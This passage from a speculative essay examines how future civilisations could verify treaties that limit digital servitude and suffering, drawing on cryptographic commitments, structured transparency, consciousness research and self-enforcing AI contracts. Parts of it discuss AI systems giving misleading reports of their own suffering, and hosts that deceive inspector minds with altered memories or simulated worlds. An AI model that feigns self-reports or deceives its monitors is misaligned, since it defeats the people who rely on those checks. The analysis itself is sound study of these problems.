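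The journal version, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), suggests that the technique could also compare personal data without anyone measuring it. T might use a similar technique to prove that all its digital workers started as copies of a design S had approved. But S would first have to examine that design. Two copies of a mind can also have very different lives, and one that was happy when S approved it may be miserable a year later.

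Cryptography looks more useful for a population cap. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) presents a way to track warheads without intrusive physical inspections. The method uses *commitments*, which are like sealed envelopes whose contents the sender can't change later, and zero-knowledge proofs about what is inside. T could commit to a register of its inhabitants and prove that the total was under the cap without revealing who they were. This wouldn't uncover people T had left off the register.

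### Releasing only the answer

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) offers a general framework for these methods. *Structured transparency* means controlling who can learn what, when they can learn it and what they can do with it. For example, a bomb-sniffing dog can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing its contents.

Suppose T agrees to run a program that examines its records every day and tells K only whether anyone is keeping servants. The framework has five components, each of which the arrangement would need:

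- *Input privacy*: nobody reads the records while the program processes them.
- *Output privacy*: K can't work backwards from the answers to other facts about T.
- *Input verification*: K can confirm that the records are genuine.
- *Output verification*: K can confirm that the agreed program produced the answer.
- *Flow governance*: neither side can change the program's question alone.

Trask and colleagues identify three obstacles. Whoever receives information can copy it and use it for something else. Useful facts often come bundled with private ones, as when someone proves their age with a driving licence that also gives their address. And if the parties appoint a trusted overseer to solve the first two problems, somebody has to watch the overseer. Modern cryptography can reduce all three, for example by letting a computer process data that it can't read.

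A yes-or-no answer protects T well while the answer is no. If the answer is yes, K will want to know where the servants are and whether T has freed them, and finding out will take a much more intrusive investigation. The parties should therefore agree in advance on what a yes allows K to see.

### No accepted test for suffering in digital minds

A monitoring program for suffering would need a definition that a computer could apply, and nobody has one for digital minds. With animals, researchers rely on behaviour and on similarities to the human nervous system. Digital minds may have neither in any recognisable form. Forethought warns that people could design digital beings that never complain. A monitoring program could miss suffering in such beings. It could just as easily report suffering that isn't there, because a system that has learned from human writing can describe agony whether or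 not it feels any. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this the *gaming problem*.

Researchers have therefore started examining how systems work internally. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew 14 indicators of consciousness from several scientific theories. One is whether a system has a shared workspace that broadcasts information to its specialised parts. They judged that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one.

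Theories of consciousness disagree about what to examine. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware, so a program could be conscious on one machine and not on another. Before an experiment with 256 people, published in 2025, supporters of this theory and of a workspace theory agreed on what each theory predicted. The results contradicted some central predictions of both. Even a perfect test for consciousness would not show whether an experience was pleasant or awful.

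Asking the systems directly helps only a little. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic inserted the pattern for a concept into a language model's internal activity, then asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best model they tested detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Its self-reports therefore partly reflected its internal activity, but far too unreliably for an inspector to depend on them.

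T and S could agree on a substitute, such as a ban on the kinds of program that both suspect of causing suffering. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests automated code review for such rules, so that no human inspector has to read the code. T might comply and still create suffering in programs that nobody had thought to ban. S should probably either accept less certainty about suffering than K can demand about servants, or insist that T build fewer minds whose feelings nobody understands.

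### Inspectors whom nobody can protect

Even with a reliable test, someone would have to carry it out in territory T controls. The factions at Tomasik's intergalactic congress could send representatives home to check compliance, but nothing would stop a home galaxy from destroying these inspectors. The galaxy might have to prove at the next congress that it had left them alone, but Tomasik doubts that anyone could verify this.

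Inspectors who travel as radio signals are at even greater risk, because they have to run on their host's computers. The host could alter their memories or show them a simulated galaxy full of happy people. It could also copy them and practise deceiving the copies first. Inspectors who bring their own hardware avoid the worst of these risks, though they travel more slowly and the host can still destroy them.

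The parties could treat an inspector's silence as proof of guilt. Baker and colleagues mention a similar presumption in nuclear non-proliferation, where refusing to cooperate counts as evidence of a violation. But accidents also silence inspectors, and a host that captured them might learn to fake their reassuring messages. A penalty would deter T only if someone nearby were strong enough to impose it.

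Tomasik's preferred remedy is to mix the factions in every galaxy (see the previous section), which would give inspectors armed allies nearby. But if one faction eliminated the others locally, the rest of the supercluster might not be able to find out, or to send a police force if it did find out.

### Contracts that enforce themselves

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) explains how advanced AI might produce the unbreakable contracts mentioned earlier. Suppose a single dominant power wants to preserve a constitution indefinitely. It builds an AI that understands the constitution and aims to enforce it, then designs every police and military robot to obey the constitution. It keeps copies of the AI in several places and occasionally reloads the original to check that later versions still have the same goal.

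Two countries could do the same with a treaty. Each would have to verify that all of the other's police and military AIs would uphold it. MacAskill thinks this should be possible in principle once people can read an AI's goals from its internal workings. Nobody would then need to protect visiting inspectors, because T's own soldiers would enforce K's terms.

The proposal still depends on solving some of the earlier problems. K would have to know that T had no secret factory building robots outside the treaty. K would also have to trust the original AI, since comparing later versions with a flawed original preserves the flaw, much as Kimpson's monitor accepted whatever had contaminated its calibration.

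An enforcer also can't limit suffering without deciding what suffers. If T and S left that to the AI, it would be deciding the question they had been unable to settle. If they wrote a definition into the treaty, a mistake could last for billions of years. MacAskill's essay discusses these institutions as one way that today's values could become permanent. If someone had made the Missouri Compromise self-enforcing in 1820, slavery might have remained legal south of the line forever.

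MacAskill notes that such treaties need not be permanent. The parties could set an expiry date or allow changes by unanimous consent, although T might then wait for the treaty to expire. An AI that commands every army is also dangerous if anyone gains control of it. Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification tools that also serve as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

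### How much privacy a settlement should protect

Defenders of privacy can point out that many people whom majorities once condemned survived because nobody looked too closely. Dutch Catholics worshipped in hidden churches, and gay men in England lived together for decades while the law made them criminals. Perfect inspectors would have found them all, and would have been as sure as K is that they were stopping a real wrong. Powers of inspection also tend to outlast their original purpose. A system that can find every servant in T's galaxies can also find every dissident, which would make it very useful to any tyrant who seized it. An extorter could use the records too, since they show what people most want to protect. And people who know that somebody may be monitoring their thoughts lose something even if nobody misuses the information.

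The first argument for openness is that it can help protect those who can't call for help. For centuries the law treated a husband's violence as a family matter, and slave owners claimed the same freedom from interference, so privacy protected abusers in both cases. Animals can't report what happens to them, and neither can minds built never to complain. Technology also raises the stakes, because a private computer might hold billions of victims, far more than a private house ever could. T's rulers can't fairly use their subjects' privacy to hide what they do to those subjects. Openness also benefits honest parties, because K has less reason to prepare for war if it can see that T is keeping its word.

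These arguments conflict less if a settlement treats large facilities differently from individual lives. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, so smaller activities stay private. A settlement could likewise leave homes alone and inspect any site that could run more than, say, 1,000 minds. As computers improved, inspections would have to cover ever smaller machines.

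Even then, a billion exempt homes with 1,000 minds each could contain a trillion minds, so the parties would also need to limit the total energy that exempt homes could use. K could check that total without entering any home. S might accept this compromise, because it would cap the suffering that inspectors could miss. A K that would lose everything if even one instance occurred could not accept any exemption, so it would have to demand inspections in every home or keep its 15 points.
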